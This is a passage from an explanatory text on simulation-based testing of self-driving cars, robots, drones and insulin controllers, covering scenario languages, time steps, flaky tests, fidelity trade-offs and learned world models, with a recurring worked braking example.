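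Timing can be a stronger reason to simulate than price, because control software is often ready before the machine it will control. A team that waits for the prototype to test its software finds mistakes when they are hardest to fix. Kovatchev and colleagues cite the Boeing 777, which Boeing designed and assembled digitally before the final ground and flight tests. In diabetes research, simulation has shortened the path from first design to human testing "from years to mere months", according to Colmegna, Toffanin and colleagues (2022) in *Recent Advances in Computer Simulation for Diabetes Treatment and Care*.

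### Repeating a situation exactly

Physical tests can't be repeated exactly. In the hotel trial, each volunteer used the two controllers one after the other, so differences in meals, sleep or stress could have hidden a small difference between the controllers. A simulator can run the same virtual patient through the same day twice and change only the controller. Kovatchev and colleagues instead varied the patient, giving three virtual patients the same meal and the same five units of insulin, so any difference in their glucose had to come from their physiology.

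The same control made some of the experiments on driving models possible. It is very hard on a real street to turn a car by exactly 4° at a junction, or to compare two scenes that differ only by an obstacle. In the braking example, a tester could keep the pedestrian, the road and the speed fixed and lengthen the detection delay in steps of a hundredth of a second until the car no longer stopped.

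A simulator can also record the true state of everything in it. A glucose sensor measures glucose in the fluid under the skin, which lags behind blood glucose, but a simulator has the exact blood value at every moment. After the Tempe crash, it was hard to establish how visible the woman had been. She appears on the car's video only about two seconds before impact, but investigators who visited the site at the same time of night found visibility considerably better than it appears in the video. In a simulated crash, the tester could look up her position and the lighting.

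### Who gets to test

Few university groups own a fleet of cars, an aircraft or a humanoid robot, so without simulators most research on testing these machines would have to happen inside companies. By 2013, 32 academic groups had used the UVA/Padova diabetes simulator. The simulator has also benefited people with diabetes who build their own insulin systems. *Efficient Closed Loop Simulation of Do-It-Yourself Artificial Pancreas Systems* describes how to use it to test such a system quickly, cheaply and without endangering anyone.

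Free simulators did the same for cars, robots and drones. CARLA, an open-source simulator released in 2017 by researchers from Intel, Toyota and a Barcelona computer-vision centre, provides towns, traffic, pedestrians and simulated cameras. A student can use it to run a driving network in closed loop on a single good computer. Gazebo, which began at the University of Southern California in 2002, simulates many kinds of robots and the objects they touch. In 2013 the US defence research agency DARPA held a contest in which teams controlled a simulated humanoid in Gazebo, and the best teams won the use of a physical one. PX4, open-source flight software for drones, has a software-in-the-loop mode that runs the real flight code on an ordinary computer with a simulated aircraft, so beginners can crash repeatedly without damaging a drone.

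Humanoid robots are still scarce enough that access is a reason to simulate. In November 2026, the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis published *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?*, which tested how well general-purpose language models could control a simulated humanoid in ten tasks. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes. With that many episodes, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 51% to 70%, so a model that scored a few points lower might be just as good. With a physical humanoid, someone would have had to reset the scene 100 times for each model and repair the robot after any bad fall.

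Results in such tests depend heavily on how the model connects to the robot. In July 2026, Anthropic reported that language models mostly failed when they had to drive a robot's joints themselves, but could complete real navigation and handling tasks when they supervised a controller that had already learned to move the body. A score such as 61 out of 100 therefore measures the model and its control method together.

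Access to simulators can be limited too. The commercial UVA/Padova software comes with 30 virtual patients by default, a tenth as many as the version the FDA accepted, and users must write their algorithms in one proprietary program. *Shortcomings in the Evaluation of Blood Glucose Forecasting* used an open Python version to avoid this requirement.

Data are harder to replace than software. Kovatchev and colleagues could simulate realistic sensor errors partly because two manufacturers, Abbott and Dexcom, shared measurements from their devices. Someone simulating a commercial radar or laser scanner needs similar help, but companies often treat the details of these sensors as trade secrets. Companies also keep most of their driving logs private, and these logs are the best record of how often people step into the road and at what distance. An outside researcher using CARLA can show that a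 car fails in some situation, but without the logs usually has to guess how common that situation is. Large companies can also afford far more computing, which matters for camera-based tests with millions of runs.

### When a physical test is the better choice

Some physical tests are so easy that simulating them would waste effort. The braking example assumes a deceleration of 7 m/s² on a dry road and 5 m/s² on a wet one. An engineer can measure both in an afternoon on an empty track, and the measurements are better evidence than any tyre model. Similarly, an engineer can run a pump into a measuring tube overnight to check whether it delivers the correct doses.

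Small, slow robots are often in the same position. Anthropic had its model Claude Opus 4.7 program a physical robot dog, whose tasks included retrieving a ball. The researcher plugged in a laptop, typed the first prompt, approved the model's commands and told it when to move on. In three trials, the model was at least ten times faster than human teams had been on every task that any of them had completed. Three trials were enough to show a difference that large, but they are too few to estimate a failure rate, because a robot that fails 60% of the time will still succeed in all three about one time in 16.

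## How a simulated test is built, run and judged

A simulated test needs an input that describes a situation, a program that plays the situation out, and a rule that turns the result into a pass or a fail. A mistake in any of them can cause a safe car to fail or a dangerous one to pass.

### From a sentence to exact numbers

Testers call the description of a situation a scenario. *A Survey on Scenario-Based Testing for Automated Driving Systems in High-Fidelity Simulation* (Zhong, Tang and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes three levels. A functional scenario is a sentence, such as "a car approaches a pedestrian standing in its lane". A logical scenario replaces the words with ranges, such as a speed of 12 to 18 m/s and a distance of 20 to 30 m. A concrete scenario has one value from each range, such as 15 m/s and 25 m. Simulators can run only concrete scenarios. *Declarative Scenario-based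 Testing with ROADLOGIC* (Bartocci, Gambi and colleagues, 2026) uses a fourth level, the abstract scenario, between the functional and logical levels. It specifies in a formal language what has to happen, but not how.

Testers can easily leave out a range. Zhong and colleagues describe a scheme that sorts the parameters into five layers: the road and its surface, signs and traffic lights, temporary changes such as roadworks, the objects and people, and the weather and light. In the braking example, the wet road belongs to the first layer, the pedestrian's dark coat to the fourth and the dusk to the fifth.

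Scenario languages let a tester write down a whole family of tests at once. In Scenic, which Fremont and colleagues published in 2019, a simplified version of the braking example takes two lines:

```
ego = new Car with speed Range(12, 18)
ped = new Pedestrian ahead of ego by Range(20, 30)
```

The car under test is usually called the "ego". Each time Scenic runs this program, it draws a speed and a distance at random and sends the resulting concrete test to a simulator such as CARLA. With a detection delay of 0.4 s, the car would hit the pedestrian in about 32% of these tests, including every test at 18 m/s and none below 14 m/s. That percentage depends on the ranges, so extending the distances to 40 m would lower it without making the car safer.

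OpenSCENARIO DSL, a language from the automotive standards body ASAM, works with conditions instead of random draws. The same situation would look roughly like this:

```
ego.drive() with:
    speed([12..18]mps, at: start)
    position([20..30]m, behind: ped, at: start)
```

A test description's starting conditions are easy to meet by picking numbers, but its end conditions are harder because a program has to work out how the vehicles should drive to reach them. For example, a description might require one car to start 10 to 20 m behind another and finish 5 to 10 m ahead of it in the same lane.

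RoadLogic, an open-source program by Bartocci and colleagues, does this by first translating the description into a chain of stages with a condition on each link: behind in the same lane, then to the left, then ahead, then back in the same lane. A logic solver looks for moves that satisfy the chain on a coarse grid with cells one metre long and one lane wide. The solver also follows rules that the description leaves out, such as no collisions and no two lane changes in a row. A motion planner then turns the coarse plan into a trajectory that a vehicle could physically follow. Finally, a monitor checks the finished run against the original description. If the run violates the description, RoadLogic rejects it and plans again.

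Bartocci and colleagues generated ten runs from each of seven descriptions. All 70 runs matched their descriptions, and most were generated within minutes. The runs resembled one another, though, because the solver tends to make a new plan by changing the last step of the old one. Choosing the starting distances and limits at random beforehand made the runs much more varied, but some did not match their descriptions and others timed out.

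One RoadLogic run met every condition for overtaking but did not show one car overtaking another. The first car moved left and got ahead, then the second car changed into the left lane behind it. The description did not require the second car to stay in its lane, and adding that condition fixed the problem. RoadLogic also drives every vehicle with the same motion planner. A tester who puts a different system in the first car cannot make it overtake, so some planned situations may never arise.

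### One time step

The simulator runs the scenario as a loop of small time steps. *Simulation Nondeterminism and Its Impact on Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems* (Osikowicz, McMinn and Shin) describes this loop with steps of 0.05 s, the default in CARLA. In the braking example, when the 0.4 s detection delay ends, the car is 19 m from the pedestrian and still moving at 15 m/s.

The simulator starts from the true state of the world, which includes every position and speed, the weather and the light. A sensor model turns this state into the image that the car's camera would record, usually by drawing the scene as a video game does, though some newer simulators generate it with a neural network. The camera network takes the image and outputs the pedestrian's position. Planning software chooses a path, in this case one that brings the car to a stop, and the controller converts it into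 a brake command. A vehicle model then calculates how the car responds, given its mass, tyres and brakes. Braking at 7 m/s², the car loses 0.35 m/s and moves forward 0.74 m during the step. The other actors move too. A pedestrian walking at 1.4 m/s would cover 7 cm, and a driver behind might react to the brake lights. The next step begins from the resulting state. The car comes to rest 43 steps later.

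Simpler simulators leave some of these stages out. Many have no sensor model and give the planning software the true position of every object. Tests in such a simulator would not expose a camera network that never detects people in dark coats, because the network is not part of the test. Many also use a "bicycle model", which merges each pair of wheels into one and ignores skidding.

The length of the time step can also change the result. In *SimFusion*, Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues (2026) ran CARLA in steps of 0.15 s for a test much like the braking example. If a brake command can take effect only at the start of a step, a detection delay of 0.5 s becomes 0.6 s. A car that should have stopped 1.4 m short of the pedestrian then reaches them at about 1 m/s.

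### Why recorded traffic stops being realistic

The easiest way to make the other actors behave like people is to replay a recording of real traffic. *DriveMLP* (2026) trains a driving model in a simulator that does this. The model controls its own car, and every other vehicle follows its recorded path regardless of what that car does.

Replay works as long as the car under test stays close to where the recorded car was. Suppose the recorded driver kept a steady 15 m/s with another car 15 m behind, and the system under test brakes for a pedestrian instead. The replayed car behind does not slow down and hits the braking car after 2.1 seconds. The test reports a crash that an attentive driver would have prevented. Replay can also hide failures. If a recorded driver braked to let the original car merge, the replayed one brakes at the same moment even when the system under test merges dangerously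 late.

*ReactSim-Bench* (2026) collects such situations to test traffic models. It changes the car's path so that replayed traffic would hit it or come very close, but keeps only paths that a real car could drive and that reasonable drivers around it could handle.

The alternative is to give the other actors a model of human behaviour, so that they brake and swerve in response. The test result then depends on that model. For example, simulated drivers who always yield would make an aggressive car look safe. *Goal-Oriented Reactive Simulation for Closed-Loop Trajectory Prediction* (2026) compared replayed traffic, reactive traffic and an even mixture of the two for training a driving model. Reactive traffic generally led to fewer collisions than replay, though its advantage shrank when the model replanned every half second. The mixture gave the most robust results. That comparison concerns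 training, so the mixture may still be a poor choice for testing.

### Putting real parts into the loop

Engineers replace the simulated parts of a test with real ones in stages. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (Valle, Ali and Arrieta, 2026) describes model-in-the-loop testing as the first stage, in which even the control algorithm is a mathematical model. In software-in-the-loop testing, the real control software runs in a simulated world. Zhong and colleagues call this the most popular kind for driving systems. By 2021, Waymo had reported more than 15 billion simulated miles.

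Software-in-the-loop tests can miss delays. In a synchronous simulation, the simulated clock stops until the software produces its output, so a slow neural network appears to respond instantly. Hardware-in-the-loop testing runs the software on the car's intended onboard computer, connected to a simulator that runs in real time. If that computer adds 0.2 s to the 0.4 s detection delay, the car in the braking example hits the pedestrian, and only the hardware test would show the collision. Because hardware tests run in real time, ten thousand ten-second tests take about 28 hours on one bench, whereas software tests can run on many rented machines at once.

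Vehicle-in-the-loop testing uses the whole vehicle. *Evaluating Interactions between Automated Vehicles and Cyclists* (2025) connected a real automated shuttle bus to a real cyclist through a virtual street. The cyclist pedalled a stationary bicycle and saw the shuttle approach. The shuttle's camera received images of the cyclist's gestures, and the shuttle reacted to them. The experimenters repeated three of the shuttle's manoeuvres on a proving ground for comparison. They also measured the delay that each part of the equipment added. Such delays can make a vehicle look worse than it is. If the equipment took 0.1 s to show a new pedestrian to a car moving at 15 m/s, the car would have 1.5 m less in which to stop.

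Mixed reality puts physical and virtual objects into a shared space, according to *Multisource human-in-the-loop digital twin testbed for connected and autonomous vehicles* (2026). For example, a real car on an empty track could brake for a pedestrian who exists only in its camera feed, which would test the real tyres and brakes without endangering anyone. *A Mixed-Reality Testbed for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) combines physical robots with virtual traffic from CARLA, partly because virtual vehicles are a cheap way to add traffic.

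| Kind of test | What is real | What it can reveal | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model-in-the-loop | Nothing | Errors in the control algorithm | Building the models |
| Software-in-the-loop | The control software | Programming errors, bad decisions | Computing time |
| Hardware-in-the-loop | Software and onboard computer | Slow computing, faulty connections | A test bench, runs in real time only |
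| Vehicle-in-the-loop | The whole vehicle | Faults between sensors, computer and brakes | A vehicle and equipment to feed its sensors |
| Mixed reality | The vehicle and its physical surroundings | Real tyre grip and motion near virtual people | A track, staff and accurate position tracking |

In *Coupled Requirements-driven Testing of CPS*, Agrawal, Zech and Vierhauser (2024) recommend testing drones in a similar order, starting with single components and moving through simulation and hardware-in-the-loop tests to flights. They advise against skipping a level because a failure at a lower level carries less risk.

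### When more detail does not help

A detailed simulator is only useful if it is detailed about the conditions that matter to the test. Agrawal and colleagues note that two popular drone simulators, Gazebo and AirSim, offer constant wind or statistical turbulence but do not model how buildings and terrain redirect the air. For testing a drone that lands between two buildings, a better wind model would improve the simulator much more than sharper images would.

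A more detailed simulation also takes longer, which leaves time for fewer tests. Sorokin and colleagues measured this trade-off with Autoware Mini, a driving system that runs on an experimental car at the University of Tartu. In their test, a pedestrian crosses the road, and the system fails if the car is still moving within one metre of the person. The detailed simulator was CARLA, with simulated laser scans and full vehicle physics. The simpler one supplied true positions and used a bicycle model of the car's motion. They repeated the experiment with a second driving system on a highway, using another pair of simulators. Each method ran for a fixed time, and a failure counted only if it also occurred in the detailed simulator.

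| Average per search | Pedestrian: tests run | Pedestrian: failures | Highway: tests run | Highway: failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap simulator only | 663 | 17 | 273 | 6 |
| Detailed simulator only | 360 | 76 | 70 | 16 |
| Both, chosen for each test | 410 | 247 | 118 | 44 |

The less detailed simulator performed poorly on its own. Its pass/fail results matched those of the detailed simulator in 78.5% of scenarios for one driving system and 62.3% for the other, but nearly all of these matches were passes. Both simulators showed a failure in only 1.7% of scenarios, and the less detailed one reproduced at most about a quarter of the failures found in the detailed one. Sorokin and colleagues write that it missed failures more often than it produced false ones, but their precision and recall figures imply the reverse.

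The combined method did best. It used a small classifier, trained on earlier pairs of runs, to predict whether the two simulators would agree on a new scenario. If the predicted chance of agreement was above 80%, the scenario ran in the less detailed simulator, and otherwise in the detailed one. Choosing the simulator at random found only 15 to 18% fewer failures, so most of the gain in both tests in the table seems to come from mixing the simulators at all, although Sorokin and colleagues credit the classifier's choices. Mixing can also miss failures. When they reran a sample of the pedestrian tests that had passed in the less detailed simulator, 20% failed in the detailed one.

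A very simple model can be enough when the requirement depends on few quantities. *Property-Guided Cyber-Physical Reduction and Surrogation for Safety Analysis in Robotic Vehicles* (Sayom and Garcia, 2025) studies a drone that should release a parachute whenever its battery runs low. A programming error stopped the release if the drone was too high or too low. The researchers reduced the drone to two modes of operation and two quantities, battery level and altitude, and reproduced the failure with a fraction of the simulation effort. However, they knew which error they were looking for, and a model reduced in this way would miss a parachute failure caused by, say, a faulty altitude sensor.

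### Turning a run into a number

After a run, the tester has a record of every position and speed and needs a verdict. Signal temporal logic is a notation for requirements on quantities that change over time. With d(t) as the distance to the pedestrian at time t, the requirement in the braking example is

G (d(t) > 0).

The G stands for "globally", so the formula means that the distance to the pedestrian is above zero at every moment of the run.

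The notation also provides a robustness value, which measures by how much a run satisfies or breaks this formula. For a comparison such as d(t) > 0, the value at each moment is d(t) itself. "Always" takes the smallest value over the run, and "eventually" takes the largest. When a requirement joins two conditions, "and" takes the smaller of their values and "or" takes the larger. The robustness value for this formula is therefore the smallest distance during the run.

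With a detection delay of 0.4 s, the car needs 15 × 0.4 + 16.07 = 22.07 m to stop, so its robustness value is 25 − 22.07 = +2.93 m. With a delay of 0.7 s, it needs 26.57 m and the value is −1.57 m. Search programs can use these values to move towards a failure, since a run with a value of 0.5 m is closer to failing than a run with 2.93 m.

The negative value, −1.57 m, is how far past the pedestrian the car would have stopped on an empty road. Many simulators instead record the actual gap, which never falls below zero. *Evaluating the Impact of Flaky Simulators on Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (Amini, Naseri and Nejati, 2023) follows the common practice of counting a minimum distance at or near zero as a collision. On that scale, impacts at 1 m/s and 4.7 m/s get the same score, so a tester who wants to know how bad a crash was has to record the impact speed too.

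Small changes to the pass/fail rule can change the verdict. Under Sorokin and colleagues' rule, which fails a car still moving within one metre of the pedestrian, the longest acceptable delay in the braking example drops from 0.595 s to about 0.53 s. *The Role of Road Features and Vehicle Dynamics* (Crespo-Rodriguez, Birchler and colleagues, 2026) lists other common measures, including the number of collisions, lane departures, following too closely, and the time to collision if nothing changed course or speed. When the pedestrian appears 25 m ahead of a car travelling at 15 m/s, the time to collision is 1.67 s.

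Formulas can also contain deadlines. Sayom and Garcia write the parachute rule as

G (battery_low ∧ airborne → F[0,Δ] deployed),

where ∧ means "and", the arrow means "implies", and F[0,Δ] means "at some moment within the next Δ seconds". The deadline makes the rule a safety property, so a single late parachute refutes it. But a parachute is either out or not, so this formula gives no useful margin unless the tester adds a quantity such as how late it opened.

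Combining several requirements in one formula causes problems when their margins have different units. Suppose the car must also never brake harder than 8 m/s². The run with the 0.4 s delay has margins of 2.93 m and 1 m/s², and the "and" rule returns the smaller number, 1. If distance were measured in kilometres, the first margin would be 0.00293, and the rule would return that instead. Testers usually divide each margin by a typical value first, and their choice of values determines which requirement dominates the score.

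### Requirements that resist a formula

A passenger would also like the car to drive courteously, but nobody has a formula for that. CARLA's standard test rules, which Osikowicz and colleagues list, cover parts of it by forbidding a car to block other vehicles, drive much more slowly than surrounding traffic or fail to yield to emergency vehicles. A tester could add that the car must never force another driver to brake harder than 3 m/s². But a car could satisfy that rule by waiting at a junction until the road was empty, which would hold up the drivers behind it.

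Salay and colleagues had difficulty defining a pedestrian in the network's input, and it is similarly difficult to define how the car should behave. Partial rules catch the obvious cases, and people have to judge the rest. *Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* (2022) warns that expert judgements of simulated runs depend heavily on the expert's experience and may be unreliable. Having several people rate the same runs independently would at least show how much they disagree, though no team can do that for a million runs.

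Even plain technical requirements often go unchecked. Agrawal and colleagues found that drone simulators typically report only whether a run finished or failed. A drone that completed its mission after straying far from its planned path, or with its battery nearly empty, would count as a success. To catch these cases, testers have to set limits on path deviation and battery level and record the data needed to check them.

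### Tests that pass and then fail

Running the same test twice can give different verdicts, which software engineers call flakiness. Osikowicz and colleagues repeated 220 short CARLA scenarios with a leading driving network, TransFuser++, and 43.6% of them were flaky. The rule against hitting other vehicles was among the most affected. The same group had earlier put the share at over 31% (Osikowicz, McMinn and Shin, 2025, *Empirically evaluating flaky tests for autonomous driving systems in simulated environments*). In MetaDrive, a lighter simulator, only 3 of 1,000 scenarios were flaky, but those tests also used simpler traffic and a different, much smaller driving network, so CARLA is probably not the only cause of the gap.

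Amini and colleagues tested five combinations of simulator and driving system and found that between 1% and 74% of tests changed verdict from one run to another, depending on the combination and the requirement. Tests that only checked whether a car kept to its lane changed verdict least often, which is consistent with the 1 to 5% that *Machine Learning-based Test Selection* reports for similar tests. In one of Amini and colleagues' examples, both runs looked realistic, but the car narrowly avoided a bicycle in the first and hit it in the second. In another, a car that had driven normally in an earlier run left the road, crossed a parking lot and crashed into a building.

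Some randomness is deliberate, such as a laser scanner that drops a few points or drivers who choose their actions by chance. The rest comes from how the software runs. Simulators built on game engines do many calculations in parallel, and the order in which they finish can vary, so rounding errors differ slightly between runs. A neural network may also take longer to process an image than it did in an earlier run, and messages between programs may arrive late. Most of these differences are tiny, but they can change the result of a test that is close to the line between pass and fail. With a detection delay of 0.58 s, the car in the braking example stops 23 cm short of the pedestrian, but it hits the pedestrian if one message arrives a single 0.05 s time step late.

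In the notation of disturbances x and system f, a test is flaky when something not included in x affects the result. A test that fails in three of ten reruns shows that the system is sensitive to small changes. The share of failed reruns does not estimate the probability of failure on the road, because the timing of calculations inside a game engine does not indicate how often such changes happen in traffic.

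Fixing the random seed, the number from which a program generates its random choices, makes those choices repeatable but does not control the order of parallel calculations. A fixed seed can also hide behaviour that would occur in real use. Valle and colleagues studied an industrial elevator dispatcher that uses randomness to choose which elevator answers a call. The simulator was deterministic and all the variation came from the dispatcher, so a test with one fixed seed would show only one of the ways the dispatcher might act in a building.

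Running each test several times gives more information than running it once, but takes more computing time. A test that fails one time in ten has a 59% chance of passing five runs in a row, and 29 runs are needed for a 95% chance of seeing it fail. Amini and colleagues found 12 to 888 more failures when they reran each test and kept the worst result. To reduce the number of reruns, they trained classifiers to identify flaky tests from a single run, with F1 scores (which combine missed cases and false alarms, 100% being perfect) of 82 to 96%. In *Advancing Cyber-Physical Systems Testing with Machine Learning*, Aliashrafi Jodat (2026) used past runs to learn readable rules that predict a test's verdict from its inputs, and found that flaky results in the training data changed the rules very little.

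Some researchers discard flaky tests, which is a bad practice in safety work because many of these tests are close to the boundary between stopping in time and hitting someone. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) proposes running each test in several simulators and trusting the failures on which they agree, since those are more likely to be genuine. But Sorokin and colleagues' two simulators agreed on hardly any failures, so the method could discard a real failure that only one simulator's physics can produce.

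Shortening a failing test can make it easier to understand and more reliable. Valle and colleagues removed parts of a test, reran the rest several times, and kept the shorter version if it still failed in a statistically similar way. They applied this to elevators, where a day of traffic contains thousands of passengers but only the few who arrive just before a bad decision may matter. They also tried it on a small wheeled robot in Gazebo, where the flakiness came mainly from the simulator and its messages. The shortened tests often reproduced the failure more reliably than the originals, because fewer events before the failure could change the course of the run.

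## Simulators that are themselves learned

In simulators such as CARLA, artists build the streets and programmers write the rules that traffic follows. Such simulators are often good enough for testing planning software that receives the true position of every object. They work less well for a network that takes raw camera images or laser scans, because the network can respond to details that nobody thought to model. Some developers therefore train the simulator on recordings of the real world.

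### What hand-built worlds leave out

*REAP* (2026), a study of automated parking, reports that CARLA has solid vehicle physics but that its artist-made objects look different enough from real ones to hinder the move from simulation to a real vehicle. *PolaRiS* (2025) tentatively attributes much of the mismatch between simulated and real robot results to slight changes in lighting and missing shadows, which people hardly notice. It addresses this by also training the robot's software on some simulated images. This makes the simulated scores more reliable but slightly changes the software being tested.

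*FlowSim* (2026) points out that a simulated image for a driving network should be judged by whether it produces the same internal representation in the network as the real image would. An image that looks perfect to a person could still produce a different representation.

Lidar, a laser scanner that measures distance by timing reflected pulses, is also hard to simulate. A basic simulation returns one exact distance for every beam. A real beam widens as it travels and may hit two objects at once, some pulses never come back, and the car moves while the scanner is still turning. Traffic simulated with hand-written rules is also unrealistic, because its drivers keep a set gap and yield according to the rules, while real drivers creep forward and change their minds.

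### Rebuilding a recorded drive

One kind of learned simulator is built from a recording of a single drive. A car with several cameras, and often a lidar, travels down a street, recording images and its exact position. Software adjusts a three-dimensional model of the street until images rendered from the recorded positions match the recorded images. A tester can then place a virtual camera wherever the car under test has moved and render the view from there.

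Neural fields store the street in a network that takes a point in space and a viewing direction and outputs a colour and a density. To compute one pixel, the renderer has to query the network at many points along the line of sight, which is slow. Gaussian splatting replaces the network with an explicit list of soft, coloured ellipsoids, often millions of them. *Real2Sim* (2026) credits this explicit form with making real-time editing possible. Each ellipsoid has a position, size, orientation, colour and opacity, and the renderer blends them from front to back:

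C = Σᵢ cᵢ αᵢ Πⱼ₍ⱼ<ᵢ₎ (1 − αⱼ)

Here C is the pixel's colour, cᵢ is the colour of the i-th ellipsoid on the line of sight, and αᵢ is the share of light that ellipsoid blocks. If the nearest ellipsoid blocks 60% and the next blocks 90%, they supply 60% and 36% of the colour, and whatever lies behind them supplies the remaining 4%.

*Instant NuRec* (2026) describes a network that produces a scene's ellipsoids in a single pass, which takes about 1.5 seconds instead of the 75 minutes needed to fit them. Across 140 scenes, driving policies (the networks that choose the car's path) ranked in the same order as with the slower method. This agreement does not show that either reconstruction matches the real road.

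The images get worse as the car leaves the recorded path. One reason is that the cameras did not record some surfaces, such as the far side of a parked van, so the model has no data for them. The other is that the recording leaves depth uncertain. If the software places a wall 25 m away when it is really 20 m away, the image from the recorded position can still be perfect, because the real and reconstructed walls lie along the same line of sight. But if the car moves 2 m sideways, the wall appears more than a degree from where it should be, which is about 40 cm at a distance of 20 m. Many such errors produce blur, double edges and floating fragments.

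*NVIDIA OmniDreams* (2026) measures how simulated video degrades as a vehicle moves away from the recorded path. Driving policies first steered freely in simulation. A reconstruction simulator (NuRec) and a generative one (OmniDreams) then each rendered every resulting path. The paper scores the videos with Fréchet video distance, which compares statistical features of simulated and real video. Near the recorded path, the two simulators scored about the same. Farther away, NuRec's video deteriorated quickly and OmniDreams's much less.

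A reconstruction's images become unreliable far from the recorded path, which limits what it can test. The scoring rule used with Nvidia's AlpaSim simulator counts a collision only if the car is within 4 m of that path. This is a sensible way to exclude unreliable images, but it excludes a collision in which the car swerves 5 m off the path to avoid a pedestrian and hits a wall. Pedestrians are also hard to reconstruct, because their limbs move and a method that fits a mostly rigid scene tends to smear them.

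### Generating the next images

A world model is a neural network that predicts what sensors would show next, given the actions taken. It can generate places that no camera recorded because it does not need a finished model of the street. Most current world models are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it in steps until an image remains.

OmniDreams works in short rounds. The driving policy outputs a path, and AlpaSim moves the car along it and moves the other traffic. A conventional program then draws the lanes and a box for each road user, as the camera would see them. The world model turns noise into realistic images in two steps, guided by this drawing, a text description of the weather and light, and stored information about earlier frames. The policy receives the new images, and the next round begins.

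Each round with four cameras covers 16 frames, or 0.53 seconds, and the car's path is fixed until the round ends. At 15 m/s, the car travels 8 m per round. In the braking example, if the network detects the pedestrian just after a round has started, the delay before braking could grow from 0.4 to 0.93 seconds. The simulated car would then hit the pedestrian at about 8 m/s, whereas the real car would stop in time. Shorter rounds reduce this error, and the single-camera version uses rounds of eight frames.

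The images also drift, because each round builds on the output of earlier ones. In 20-second runs, the video distance from real driving rose from 96 in the first five seconds to 268 in the last five. This improved on an earlier training method, which went from 109 to 409, but a car that meets a pedestrian at second 18 is still tested on worse images than one that meets a pedestrian at second 3. The computing power required is another drawback. One high-end Nvidia processor can generate a single camera view in real time, but Nvidia used 16 of them to produce four views at 105 frames per second.

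Nvidia then compared four policies on 501 scenes in OmniDreams and in NuRec. Both simulators ranked the policies in the same order by total collisions and road departures. The report overstates this result by calling it direct evidence that OmniDreams is a faithful proxy for the real world. Two unrelated rankings of four policies would match one time in 24. Three of the four policies were the same network, Alpamayo 1.5, with four, two and one cameras, so their order was easy to guess. The comparison also included no new road driving.

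### Waymo's world model

In February 2026, Waymo announced its own world model, built on Genie 3, Google DeepMind's general-purpose model for generating interactive environments. Genie 3 was trained on a very large and varied collection of videos. Waymo trained it further for driving, so that it generates camera images as well as lidar scans that match Waymo's sensors.

Engineers can control the model in three ways. They can change the car's driving actions, for example to test whether it could safely have gone ahead in a recorded event instead of yielding. They can set the scene layout, which includes the roads, the traffic signals and the behaviour of other road users. They can also use language to change the weather or the time of day, or to describe a whole new scene, such as Waymo's examples of a tornado and an elephant. The model can also convert ordinary dashcam video into a simulation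 with both camera and lidar data.

All this comes from Waymo's own announcement, which shows many videos but gives no figures for how well the generated lidar matches real scans or how often tests in simulation and on the road give the same result. Waymo's remark that reconstructions break down far from the recorded route is consistent with Nvidia's measurements. The lidar in converted dashcam videos is harder to judge because there is no real scan of the same moment to compare it with. A dashcam doesn't record distances, so the model has to infer them from the picture.

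Small errors in distance could change the result of a test. In the braking example, an engineer could use the layout control to put a pedestrian 25 m ahead of the car and use language to set the time to dusk. With a detection delay of 0.4 s, the car stops with 2.9 m to spare. If the generated pedestrian appears 3 m nearer than the layout specifies, this car fails a test it should pass, and if the pedestrian appears 3 m farther away, a slightly worse car can pass when it should fail.

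Waymo also reports that simulations become harder to compute and to keep stable the longer they run. To address this, it developed a more efficient variant, which it shows simulating fast freeway traffic and a busy neighbourhood. Waymo says this variant needs far less computing and stays realistic, but does not publish a measure of drift like Nvidia's.

### Traffic that reacts

OmniDreams relies on AlpaSim to move the other cars, whereas BirdDreams, from Nvidia and the Korean institute KAIST, predicts the traffic along with the images. Seo, Seo and colleagues (2026) trained BirdDreams on about 670 hours of driving to generate two videos at once, one from the car's camera and one showing the same scene from above as simple coloured shapes.

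The overhead view makes motion easier to learn. In a camera image, a distant car moves only a few pixels and may disappear behind a truck. In the overhead view, every pixel covers the same 14 cm of road, and vehicles rarely hide one another. The two halves of the network exchange information throughout, so the overhead view can supply positions and the camera view details such as the colour of a traffic light.

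The overhead view also helps the model follow the driving commands. If the car drives 6 m forward, the program shifts the last overhead image by about 42 pixels, which shows how the scene would look if nothing else had moved. The network uses the shifted image as a guide and adds the movement of other road users. This reduced the average distance between the requested and generated paths to 3.8 m on one set of driving clips and 3.4 m on another, from 5.9 and 5.4 m with a version of OmniDreams. These errors are still large for a braking test, but Seo and colleagues had to estimate the paths from the videos with another network, and that may account for part of the error.

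In their examples, a crossing car stops when the test car refuses to yield, and a following car slows after the test car cuts in. To see whether such reactions were typical, they showed 25 people pairs of videos, one from BirdDreams and one from the OmniDreams version, in which the test car did something it had not done in the recording. Both models received the same road map. The viewers found the traffic more realistic in BirdDreams in 57% of 375 comparisons and in the OmniDreams version in 24%, and the rest were ties. The viewers reported a missing reaction in BirdDreams in 11% of comparisons and in the other model in 19%, but they listed faults only for the video they liked less, so the true shares could be higher.

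These are judgements of plausibility, since nobody compared the reactions with what real drivers do after the same manoeuvre, which would be hard to arrange safely. The same manoeuvre can end in a collision with one random seed and a near miss with another. This variety helps testers find dangerous outcomes, but the share of seeds that end in a crash cannot be used to estimate the real crash rate until someone has shown that simulated drivers brake as often and as hard as real ones.

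Simpler learned traffic models, which predict positions but not images, have a related flaw. *Beyond Simulation* (2025) found that they work best when they control every vehicle in the scene. But the system under test controls one of the vehicles, and it may drive in ways the model would never produce.

### Scoring robots inside a video model

Robot researchers have gone further in comparing learned simulators with physical tests, partly because a robot that drops an object does little harm. The largest comparison covered here is Google DeepMind's *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025), for which Choromanski, Devin and colleagues adapted the video generator Veo 2 to predict the views of four cameras around a two-armed robot from its planned movements. They tested eight versions of a robot policy on five tasks, such as putting grapes into a box, and ran more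 than 1,600 physical trials for comparison.

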